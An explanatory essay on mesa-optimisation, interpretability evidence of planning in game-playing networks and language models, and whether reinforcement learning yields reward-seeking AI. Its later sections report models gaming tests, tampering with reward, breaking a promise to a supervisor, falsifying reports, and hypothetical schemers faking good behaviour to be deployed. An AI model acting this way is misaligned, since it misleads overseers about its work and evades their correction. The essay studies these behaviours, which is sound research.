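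A controller can be effective without searching. A thermostat corrects the temperature whenever it drifts. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, and nothing in it represents the target. A guided missile may track its target and calculate its course from a formula. It would then have both a model of the world and an objective, but it would still fail the definition because it doesn't search. A chess program acts as a controller during the game, where every move counts, but uses selection to choose each move. Demski regards search inside a controller as the best known way to build a powerful one, but thinks that systems become "agent-like" before that stage. A controller without search could be severely misaligned, but it would not plan a betrayal.

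The line between selection and control is hard to draw exactly. Someone choosing among slot machines has the same options at every turn, as in selection, but wins or loses real money with every pull, so Demski classes this as a control problem. The essay ends by considering whether the terms describe two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system.

### Whether humans meet the definition

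Humans are the standard example of a mesa-optimiser, with evolution as the base optimiser. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, but people search for ways to get other things they want, and some choose to have no children. Matthew Barnett argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) that humans don't meet the definition. People making a decision usually consider three or four options at most, so habits and rules of thumb have already eliminated most of the possibilities before any comparison starts. Barnett also doubted that anyone could extract a consistent objective function from a human brain.

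Barnett added that a system can pursue the wrong thing without searching. In a simple maze game with chests and keys, a small network might learn to follow the wall until a key is in sight and then move towards it. This strategy may earn reward well in training but badly elsewhere. An observer would say that the network wants keys, although it only applies a simple rule.

A commenter replied with a story about three prisoners. Alice thinks about escaping all day. Carol never plans an escape, though she would walk out through an open door. Bob behaves like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour planning an escape. Psychologically, Bob is much more like Carol, but a prison that can hold Carol will probably fail to hold Alice or Bob. It therefore matters for safety whether an appreciable part of a system's behaviour comes from searching for ways to reach a bad goal, even if most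 of it does not. The story answers Barnett's point about humans but not the one about keys, because a rule that misfires can do damage without any search.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) uses terms from statistics to distinguish searching for an answer from applying what one has learned. Direct optimisation works out the best response to a situation on the spot, as a chess program does when it explores a tree of possible moves. Amortised optimisation learns a mapping from problems to good answers and then applies it to new problems. The learning takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses, as an accountant spreads the cost of a machine over the years it is used.

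With unlimited time, a direct optimiser finds the best solution that exists, which may look nothing like its earlier behaviour. With more computation, an amortised optimiser gets better at estimating what the solutions in its training data imply, so its behaviour should stay closer to those data. Millidge therefore expected amortised systems to be safer in general, and thought that classic worries about superintelligence were about direct optimisers. Many systems combine the two. The Go program AlphaGo used a learned network to guide its tree search, and people mostly act out of habit but can plan when a task is new and they have the energy.

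In these terms, a mesa-optimiser is a direct optimiser that has formed inside an amortised one. Some problems may be so varied that the best mapping a network can learn is a procedure for solving each one from scratch.

The table applies the four distinctions to five systems.

| System | Searches internally on a represented objective? | Solver or agent, in Skalse's senses | Selection or control | Direct or amortised |
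|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Acts on its environment, solves no optimisation problem | Control | Neither if an engineer wrote the rule, amortised if training produced it |
| Tree-search chess program | Yes, but programmers wrote the search, so it is not a mesa-optimiser | Both, though its environment is only the game | Control in the game, selection for each move | Direct, often with amortised guidance |
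| Image classifier | Generally no | Neither | Neither, though selection produced it | Amortised |
| Language model | Unsettled, and may vary with the task | An agent if developers let it act, otherwise usually neither | Control when it acts, with selection if it compares options | Mainly amortised, with some direct optimisation in written reasoning |
| Human | Sometimes, though Barnett doubts that the objective is explicit | Both | Control, with selection when planning | Both |

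The chess program is the only one of the five that clearly passes the mesa-optimiser paper's test, and its objective is to win a game that ends. The thermostat fails it, although it reliably controls the temperature. Whether language models pass depends on whether they search internally, a question researchers have so far studied most thoroughly in smaller networks that play games.

### Planning in networks that play Sokoban

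Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Several teams have studied a network design called DRC, which has a memory and repeats its calculations three times before each move. Its developers gave it no simulator of the game or planning algorithm. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examined a version with a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target and −0.1 for every step.

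In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, a probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given only the board. The predictions formed routes between boxes and targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network appeared to replace those that turned out to be blocked.

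These routes help to cause the network's moves, as the team showed by editing them. They built 200 levels with a short and a long way to reach the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long way to push one box to its target. Normally the network takes the short way. In the network's internal activity, the researchers marked the short way as unused and wrote in the first step of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the network took the long way to the boxes in 98.8% of cases and pushed the box the long way in 80.6%. With random edits of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

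Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues used harder levels and found that a probe could predict pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Although the network has a plan, they concluded, with low confidence, that it does not find it by search, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They could not find a stored value for each plan, and the thinking time a level required did not match the amount of work it took a standard search algorithm.

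Some of the same researchers reached a different verdict after examining the weights themselves. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the network stores its plans in particular channels, each of which stands for movement in one direction. When they erased the memory of these 59 channels, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 remaining channels lowered it by 10.5%. The planning works in stages:

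1. The network marks a few possible moves next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. At each round of calculation, its weights extend these fragments by a square or so, straight ahead where possible and otherwise around a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a fragment and erase it.
4. Where two routes for a box compete, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

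The team concluded that mesa-optimisers that act on an environment do exist. The network has competing candidates and a mechanism for choosing among them, which is most of what the definition requires. Its objective is less clear. The strength of a stored route works somewhat like an estimate of its value, but it does not depend on the route's length, although the training reward penalises every step. The network usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a short route meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The search's objective therefore differs slightly from the reward, as Hubinger and colleagues had predicted, though the difference is harmless here.

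The candidates in this search are routes across one board. A route stops extending when it reaches a target or an obstacle, and there is nothing left to plan once every box is in place.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. They removed the tree search and kept the network, which takes one position as input and outputs a move in a single pass. The network alone still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It was trained to imitate the results of tree searches by an earlier version, so it is an amortised optimiser trained on data from a direct one.

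The team started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In each, the best line of play has at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply as one. The researchers replaced the network's activity at a single square with its activity from a slightly altered position, and measured how much less likely the right first move became. Replacing the activity at the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. In one layer, the average effect would cut the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. A probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained copy of the network.

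This is strong evidence that the network considers a future move when choosing the present one. But Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play, which they would call search, and they chose positions where look-ahead was likely. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) filled part of this gap by showing that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, though how it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

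Look-ahead does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network "forgets", where the winning move ranks first partway through the calculation but not at the end. In these cases, preferences learned in training override the result of looking ahead. A network can therefore contain a working search whose result does not determine its behaviour, which makes it risky to infer a system's goals from the search alone. The search is also narrow. It covers a few continuations of one game and stops after a fixed number of layers, whether or not a better move remains to be found.

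### Language models and written reasoning

Evidence of planning in language models is narrower in scope. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. It then wrote a line that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word internally, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. The candidates here are rhymes, and the plan extends only to the end of the line. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt studied, whereas their account of the Sokoban weights applies to every level.

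Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before answering, which gives them another way to search. A single pass through the network has a fixed length, which Millidge thought left little room for a powerful search. But the model reads its earlier words at each new pass, so a search could extend over thousands of passes. Millidge described step-by-step reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimisation.

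Whether a model that reasons in text meets the mesa-optimiser definition depends on what the reasoning contains. Suppose a model proposes three repairs for a faulty program, runs the tests on each and keeps the one that passes. It has candidates, a score and a choice, so the model together with its text is searching. A model that adds up a column of figures line by line has no candidates to compare and is only calculating. The search can be counted as internal even though the text lies outside the network, because the network writes the text and acts on it, and the system that people use includes both. The written steps may leave out part of the calculation, and Millidge raised the possibility that a model could hide information for its later passes in the wording.

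In the repair example, the score comes from the user's request, not from a mesa-objective fixed in training. The user could ask for a slower program next, and the same model would search for that. The search ends when a repair passes or the model reaches its text limit. Whether a model also has lasting goals of its own that affect how it handles such requests is a separate question, which Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues regard as unresolved.

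### Search and open-ended goals

A search needs a way to rank its candidates, but these may be only paths across a board or endings for a line of verse. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system that searches would have a coherent objective, but acknowledged in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. A system with a coherent objective also need not pursue it without limit.

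The Sokoban network provides a small test, because it does seek one resource, time to compute. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in circles before touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Its plans improved faster during these detours than at other times. When the researchers made it stand still for six steps at the start of a level, so that it could compute without moving, about three quarters of the early detours disappeared. Training had evidently produced a way to gain computing time, which is useful on almost any difficult level, much as instrumental convergence would suggest. But most of the detours begin within the first five steps, while the plan is still forming, and making the network stand still for more than sixteen steps slightly lowers its success rate. It gains time only for the current puzzle, and its plans do not extend beyond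 that puzzle.

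## What a training signal does to the system it trains

The Sokoban network plans by a criterion that differs slightly from the reward its developers used to train it. Such differences are possible because a reward acts on a system from outside, by changing its weights. The arithmetic of a single training step shows that the system itself needs to contain little of the reward.

### One step of reinforcement learning

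Suppose that a policy has two actions, A and B, and a single adjustable number, θ. It chooses A with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ)),

which is 0.5 when θ is 0 and approaches 1 as θ grows. Policy-gradient algorithms adjust a policy directly, so that rewarded actions become more probable. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, waits for the policy to act and then adds to θ

step size × reward × slope.

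The slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes with θ. It equals 1 − p if the policy chose A and −p if it chose B.

Suppose the policy starts with a probability of choosing A of p = 0.5, and the step size is 0.1. If the policy chooses A and the reward is 1, θ goes up by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the probability of A rises to about 0.5125. If the reward is 2, θ goes up by 0.1 and the probability rises to about 0.525. A reward of 0 leaves the policy unchanged, and a reward of −1 lowers the probability of A to about 0.4875.

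The reward is a multiplier in this sum. Doubling it doubles the change in θ, but does not give the policy more of something it wants. After the change, the reward has no further role. The finished policy consists of θ and the formula for p, neither of which represents a reward.

Averaged over both actions, the expected change in θ is

0.1 × p(1 − p) × (reward for A − reward for B).

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the policy almost always or almost never chooses A. Once the probability of A has reached 0.99, another reward of 1 for choosing A moves θ by only 0.001, so further reward hardly changes the policy. If the probability of A stays at one in a thousand, the chance that A never occurs in 500 attempts is about 61%. The algorithm cannot reinforce an action that the policy has not tried, however large the reward would have been.

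When a task takes several actions, training needs a rule for dividing the credit among them. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, explains that basic policy-gradient methods reinforce each action in proportion to its return. The return is the sum of the rewards from that point on, with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, and three actions lead to a single reward of 1 at the end, their returns are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Developers of language models usually give one reward for a whole response, and every word in it then has the same return. Rewarding a correct answer therefore reinforces a lucky guess in the working as much as the sound steps around it. Sound steps are reinforced more than lucky guesses only over many responses, because they appear more often in those with correct answers.

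### Turner's argument

Researchers often describe reinforcement learning as producing agents whose goal is to maximise their total reward. Maier and colleagues point out that even the field's most influential textbook puts it this way. Alex Turner objected to this description in 2022, arguing that trained agents do not, in general, optimise reward. He was writing about policy-gradient methods without a built-in model of what actions lead to. He called an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward.

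Turner's example was a person eating pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal: that these friends are fun, that the shop is close, that one takes out a wallet at the till. The reward strengthens thoughts about reward itself only if they also led to the meal. Turner suggested replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", which doesn't suggest pleasure.

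He applied the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens the robot's habits of recognising rubbish, picking it up and carrying it to the bin. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. It could press the button itself, but its decisions still come from the rubbish-collecting habits that training built. If it foresees that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish, it has a reason not to press it.

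Selecting for high reward does not necessarily produce agents that want reward. Turner argued that if it did, evolution should have produced people whose main aim is to spread their genes. Training also selects for seeking anything that always accompanies the reward. In the earlier example of a maze whose exit is always red, training selects equally for seeking reward, exits and red things.

Another reply relies on proofs that certain learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. These proofs assume that the agent tries every option. Turner observed that such an algorithm would eventually send a person across the world to take cocaine, because the reward is so large. Real learners do not try every option, and one that did would soon do something fatal.

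Turner's argument shows that a system doesn't necessarily want reward just because training rewards it, but it does less to show that reward-seeking is unlikely. If selection equally favours wanting the reward and wanting anything that accompanies it, such as red things, it gives no reason to expect the system to want red things instead. What the system wants must then depend on something else, such as which ideas it already has when training begins.

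### Systems that do optimise reward

Turner accepted that some systems are exceptions by design. One is AIXI, a theoretical agent whose definition tells it to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of his argument, adds practical cases. In best-of-n sampling, a program has a language model write several responses, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest scorer. AlphaGo, in each simulated game, picks the move with the highest value of

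Q + u,

where Q is the average estimate of winning from the positions that follow the move, and u is a bonus for moves it has explored little. In both systems the score is part of the procedure that chooses the output, so nobody needs to guess whether the system uses it.

A more troublesome case in the same discussion involves two slot machines, only one of which pays. A simple network with no memory and no input, trained while the left machine pays, learns to choose left. If training then stops and the right machine becomes the one that pays, the network goes on choosing left forever. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can instead be shown the rewards it has received and trained while the paying machine changes many times. Afterwards, with its weights frozen, it will try the wrong machine perhaps five times after a change and then switch to the other.

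The second network has learned to treat a run of failures as evidence of a swap. Suppose the good machine pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. Each failure is four times as likely if a swap has happened. If the odds on a swap start at 1 to 500, four failures bring them to 256 to 500, and a fifth brings them to 1,024 to 500, at which point switching is the better choice. The training algorithm does not represent machines or swaps, yet it has produced a policy that tracks reward. The mechanics of a training algorithm therefore do not rule out that a system it trains will optimise reward.

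This limits Turner's argument, although the network only has to pick the better of two machines, again and again. It also receives its reward as an input while it works, which few chat models do. Chat models may still infer what a grader is likely to reward from the wording of a task or the files around it.

The people who design training systems also select for reward, by keeping the algorithms, network designs and data that produce high-scoring policies. This selection makes a policy more likely to score highly, even if it has no representation of reward, but it doesn't give the policy a desire for high scores.

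A rival to Turner's account is that reward is a success metric. On this view, an agent has target states, such as eating an ice cream, and a measure it uses to learn which states are worth pursuing. Agents seldom aim at the measure itself, but they need it to compare options. An animal that keeps learning has to choose between a food source it knows and an unexplored one that may be better, and it can compare them only on a common scale. Neuroscientists have found signs of such a scale in animal brains.

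How well this applies to an AI system depends on what one counts as part of the system. The two-action policy and its training algorithm together improve the reward, which is their success metric, but the policy alone, with θ frozen, has no success metric. A system that kept learning while people used it would fit the rival view much better. Even then, having a scale for comparing options need not imply that the agent always wants to score higher on it.

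### Turner's revision and the question of cheating

By 2025, language models often passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers instead of solving the problem, and people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. Turner's *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) replies that the term "reward hacking" has covered two different things since 2016. In reward optimisation, a system tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for instance by altering the reward function to always return the largest number the computer can store. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce highly rewarded work. Turner thought practically all the observed cases were specification gaming.

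He divided his original position into three claims:

1. Reward is not by definition what a trained agent optimises.
2. In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
3. Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily optimise the reward signal.

Turner stands by the first two. The third is a prediction, for which he cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They led Claude by gradual steps towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of some 33,000 trials, although the function was plainly broken. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiment to support a warning that reward-seekers may try to seize the reward process. The two readings are compatible, because the experiment shows that training can lead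 a model to tamper, but the low rate is evidence that tampering was not a main aim of this one. The experiment also provides little evidence about systems that want reward but see no point in tampering.

Turner did withdraw one argument. In 2022 he had reasoned that reward-seeking could become a system's main aim only if it took hold early in training, when the system would not yet have a concept of reward. Similarly, people grow fond of their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about pursuing reward can therefore occur from the start of reinforcement learning, which can then strengthen them. In the two-action example, these thoughts correspond to an action whose starting probability is well above zero because of pretraining.

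Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, for two further reasons. Models may have picked up the stereotype that clever AIs are always after reward, and act it out. Developers also turned out to be able to steer language models more easily than he had expected, so someone who wanted a reward optimiser could probably train one. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one unprompted. His prediction would fail if a credible published result described a system that

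- chose more reward without the task over the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time in varied settings,
- came to do so through standard training, without instructions or demonstrations to that effect, and
- tried to influence the reward signal itself instead of merely finding an unintended solution.

A second prediction requires further evidence that reinforcement learning alone was responsible. For example, the result would have to recur in a model trained without any text about AI, or persist after researchers removed the stereotype of the misbehaving machine.

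Commenters questioned how much the distinction matters. One thought that OpenAI's o3 model did something in between: it seemed to be trying to "solve the task", by a standard closer to the reward than to what people meant, but would probably not tamper with the reward itself if it could. Another doubted that the difference matters once a model is in use, when there is usually no reward number to overwrite. Someone replied that developers would need to guard the reward mechanism much more closely against a system whose goal was the number itself. Another case was an AI that had been asked to make a program run faster and altered the timer to read zero. A commenter was inclined to treat the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which makes this specification gaming, but admitted that there are borderline cases.

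The timer example shows that the border depends on which parts of the apparatus count as the reward. Turner's definitions help state what has and hasn't happened, but they are less useful for ranking dangers, because a system that fakes its results can do serious harm even if reward is not its goal.

### Why trained models miss their objective

A system might fail to maximise its training objective even if nothing about its aims were in doubt. Maier and colleagues, whose three sources of error appeared in the background section, express the total shortfall as a sum. Write L for the loss on the cases a model will really meet. Then

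L(trained model) − L(best possible function) =
[L(trained model) − L(best fit to the training data)]
+ [L(best fit to the training data) − L(best network of that size)]
+ [L(best network of that size) − L(best possible function)].

The brackets contain the optimisation error, the estimation error and the approximation error, in that order. Suppose the best possible image classifier would mislabel 2% of new pictures, and the best network of the chosen size would mislabel 3%. Suppose also that the network fitting the training pictures most closely would mislabel 5%, and the network that training actually produced mislabels 6%. The errors are then 1, 2 and 1 percentage points, and the shortfall is 4 percentage points.

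Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be negative, which is not quite right for the optimisation error. Stopping training early can prevent a network from learning accidental features of its training pictures. If the trained network mislabelled only 4.5% of new pictures, its optimisation error would be −0.5 points. Their conclusion still holds, because a trained network can never do better than the best network of its size. The total shortfall is therefore at least as large as the approximation error, which would be zero only if some setting of the weights reproduced the best possible function exactly.

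Where a trained system falls short matters more than how far it falls short. A vast number of functions give the same outputs on a finite set of examples but different outputs elsewhere. Maier and colleagues mention a vision model that learned to recognise insects from natural photographs but failed on insects against unusual backgrounds, because it had learned to associate insects with leaves. More training on similar photographs would raise its score without exposing the mistake.

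A model can also change the conditions that determine its score, a complication called performativity. For example, a recommendation system alters what its users like, so the objective changes while the algorithm is optimising for it, and the best recommendations for last year's users may be poor ones for this year's.

These results undermine the second step of the five-step argument, at least where the score is the training objective. No reasonably complex trained model reaches the maximum score, but falling short is not evidence of modest aims. The insect classifier falls short and has no aims at all, and an agent could fall short because it was determinedly pursuing something else.

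### Different motives, same score

If the training signal depends only on what a system does, then two systems that behave alike in training get the same updates, whatever their reasons. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from this point and analyses a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that affect its actions. For example, one pattern might make the model more likely to grab when rubbish is near. Training strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded actions, so we should expect a trained model to have patterns whose effects cause training to strengthen them.

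A motivation, in this scheme, is a pattern that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to some result. The result can be as trivial as closing an open bracket, and the definition doesn't specify the internal mechanism. To predict which motivations will last, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal diagram and ask how much a pattern would increase its influence by pursuing a given result. In the diagram for a coding agent, actions affect the number of tests passed and the score from a reward model. These add up to the reward, which determines which patterns influence the model after training.

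Whether training strengthens a habit can depend on what the system is able to do. Suppose a model habitually acts to raise the number in the log file where the computer records its rewards. If it edits the file and leaves the real reward unchanged, training does not strengthen the habit. If it cannot edit the file and its best option is to pass the tests, the real reward rises along with the number, and training does strengthen the habit.

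A model with any of three kinds of motivation can earn the highest possible reward in the coding example. Fitness-seekers aim at whatever gets their behaviour reinforced or gets them deployed. They include reward-seekers, which choose actions because they expect them to be rewarded. Schemers want something beyond deployment, such as a world with more paperclips in the distant future, and perform well in training because they must be deployed to bring it about. The third kind is a mixture of narrower habits with no overall aim behind them, such as passing tests in programming tasks and flattering the user in conversation. Mallen and Shlegeris call this mixture a kludge.

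In the formula for the expected change in θ, let A now be reasoning about the grader and B be doing the task as intended. If both always lead to passing answers, the difference in reward is zero and training favours neither. If some of the tests are wrong, so that A earns 0.9 on average and B earns 0.8, training slowly makes A more likely. A kludge that included the habit of passing faulty tests would also earn 0.9, so nobody could tell it apart from reasoning about the grader by the score alone.

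Other considerations affect which motivation appears. Mallen and Shlegeris group them as implicit priors, by analogy with the probabilities a statistician assigns before seeing the data:

- Pretraining leaves a model with habits of its own, and many models finish training without using profitable cheats that they never happened to try.
- One general aim may be simpler to store in the weights than many special ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers.
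- Far more long-term goals than kinds of fitness-seeking exist, which favours schemers.
- Habits act faster than reasoning about rewards, and reasoning about rewards is faster than working out how rewards serve a distant goal.
- A schemer that only ever needs to earn reward may lose the unused part of its reasoning and become a plain reward-seeker.

These considerations support different conclusions, and nobody knows their relative strengths. The counting argument in particular depends on treating each goal as about equally likely, and the same kind of baseline caused problems for measuring optimisation in bits. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that even dangerously capable systems will not behave in the way that earns the most reward, because developers will not have optimised them indefinitely.

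Motivations may also differ in intensity. Some might maximise a result, while others only tend to produce more of it than usual. Details of the training algorithm can favour the weaker kind. Many algorithms limit how much the probability of an action can change in one step, typically to around 20%. Redwood Research notes that beyond this limit a higher return brings no further reinforcement. A reward-seeking system that gambled on enormous returns would therefore do worse than one that valued returns only up to a point.

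Redwood Research distinguishes a model that wants a high reward for the whole episode from one that cares only about the return on its current action. The two behave identically when there is one reward at the end of each task, but might behave differently if separate actions earned separate rewards. A third type wants influence over how the deployed model behaves, and would give up reward to keep that influence. Developers could try to tell it from a reward-seeker by truthfully offering a high reward for doing something harmful or useless, though this works only if the model believes the offer. The reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developers would then try to remove the tendency, while the influence-seeker would decline so as not to be found out.

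Developers look for signs of reward-seeking before releasing a system, and change the training when they dislike what they find. This selects against obvious reward-seekers, but it may favour either systems that behave well or systems that are better at appearing to.

In a clarification of May 2026, Mallen wrote that motives matter because systems that behave almost identically in training can behave very differently afterwards. Mallen also conceded that the model leaves out something large, which a commenter on the original essay had raised. It doesn't cover what a system might come to want by reflecting on its own aims, which Mallen thought might even be the main source of AI motivations. Culture, as well as natural selection, has strongly shaped human motives, and Mallen expects something similar once AI systems can keep memories and pass ideas to one another over long periods. The training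 signal would then determine even less of a system's motives than the model suggests.

### Measuring reward-seeking by changing beliefs

A reward-seeker should act differently if it comes to believe that the grader, the automatic process that scores its work, rewards something else. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this to distinguish motives that ordinary training scores cannot tell apart. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader favours one style of programming and another authority favours the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy leans more than the other towards the style its documents say the grader favours, beliefs about the grader are affecting what the model does.

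A model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style may assume that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. This problem spoiled earlier attempts, and giving the other authority the opposite preference deals with it. The team used documents instead of instructions because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may suspect a test. As a check, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases. It did worst with the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

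Across four snapshots of o3 from a capabilities training run with no safety training, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences grew as training progressed, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks. The balance between the other authorities changed little.

In the most striking test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it could not finish its task without it. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents had said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they had said that it rewards honesty. An early snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late snapshot and about 2 in the early one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

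Training that rewards cheating had a related effect. The team tested two models that had learned to alter the tests when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks. On short problems, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

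The o3 figures come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in ways the team did not notice, though this would not easily explain why the effect grew between snapshots, or why it grew mainly for the grader. Højmark and colleagues also report internal evidence from newer models. In Claude Fable 5, researchers at Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader, and suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Some policies therefore now represent what rewards them, although a policy need not do so.

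None of these results meets the conditions of Turner's prediction. The o3 snapshot used a forbidden tool to finish its task and did not touch the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks the grader's approval as an end or as a means. But the results weaken the broader expectation behind Turner's third claim, that beliefs about reward would have little influence on what trained systems do.

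Whether models' behaviour in graded episodes reveals a goal is still in dispute. A contributor to *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argued that Anthropic's Opus models make their work look successful because of something like an overpowering urge. The contributor wrote that it is easy to get Opus to agree that its users dislike this but almost impossible to get it to act accordingly, which would be odd if it were trying to satisfy them or even to fool a careless judge. The reply cited the belief experiments as evidence that models adapt to what they think the grader wants. Both explanations could be right about different models, or about the same model in different settings, since Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the task.

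## Ways in which maximising can be limited

Even a trained system that does pursue a goal, whether reward or something else, need not pursue it without limit. "Unbounded" can mean five different things. An agent may insist on the best option it can find rather than accept one that is good enough. Its utility function may have no upper limit. Extra resources may always help it a little, rather than stop helping at some point. Its goal may cover the whole universe forever rather than one room for an hour. And it may care about how the world turns out rather than about what it does itself.

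The table lists the answers to these questions for four cases. The paperclip counter is an imaginary agent that maximises expected utility, where utility is 1 if at least 100 paperclips exist and 0 otherwise.

| Question | Superhuman chess program | Thermostat | Paperclip counter | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best option or good enough? | The best move it finds in the time allowed | Neither, since it compares no options | The best | Usually good enough |
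| Upper limit on utility? | Yes, the value of a win | It has no utility function, though an observer could fit one that peaks at the set temperature | Yes, 1 | Unknown |
| Do more resources always help? | More computing time usually does, but no legal move can obtain any | No, not once the heater can keep the room warm | Yes, at least slightly, unless acting has a cost | Often, but by less and less |
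| How far does the goal reach? | To the end of the game | One room, at the present moment | Everywhere and forever, unless someone sets a deadline | Mostly to nearby people and years, sometimes much further |
| Outcomes or own actions? | The outcome of the game | Neither, since it follows a rule | Outcomes | Both |

A top chess program always plays the highest-scoring move it has found, and no human can beat it. But it doesn't try to take over a second computer, although the extra power would improve its play, because it chooses only among legal moves and scores them only by the position on the board. A faster machine therefore makes it better at chess without giving it other goals.

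Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* speculates that engineers could safely build very powerful optimisers if they knew how to confine each one to a domain. It compares optimisation to electricity, which carries dangerous amounts of energy but which engineers understand well enough to rely on it staying inside its wires. It also warns that some systems may stay inside their domain only for a time. Chess is an easy case because the rules fix every possible move, whereas nobody has a similar list of the possible actions in running a business.

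### A bounded goal that is never finished

The paperclip counter may never stop working, even though its goal is modest and its utility function is bounded at 1. Suppose it has made 100 paperclips but puts the probability of success at 0.99 because it might have miscounted. If a careful recount would catch 99% of possible shortfalls, and the agent could then make the missing paperclips, recounting would raise the probability of success to 0.9999 and expected utility by 0.0099. If recounting has no downside, a maximiser will do it. It will then look for a way to remove the remaining 0.0001 probability of failure, perhaps with better cameras, and then with a factory to make better cameras. Its goal is insatiable because more resources always serve it at least a little better.

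In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for an AI turning most resources into infrastructure at humanity's expense. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 12* gives his example of an AI that wants only ten paperclips. Even when it seems to have finished, it always values greater certainty about the count more than stopping.

A maximiser won't always seek extra certainty if getting it carries a penalty. If the recount is split into two smaller checks that each catch nine-tenths of the remaining errors, the first raises the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of 0.009, and the second raises it to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009. A third would gain only 0.00009. If the designers subtract 0.0001 from the agent's utility for every check, it will do two and stop. This works only if the penalty covers everything the agent might do. An agent penalised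 for using its own electricity but not other people's has a reason to use theirs.

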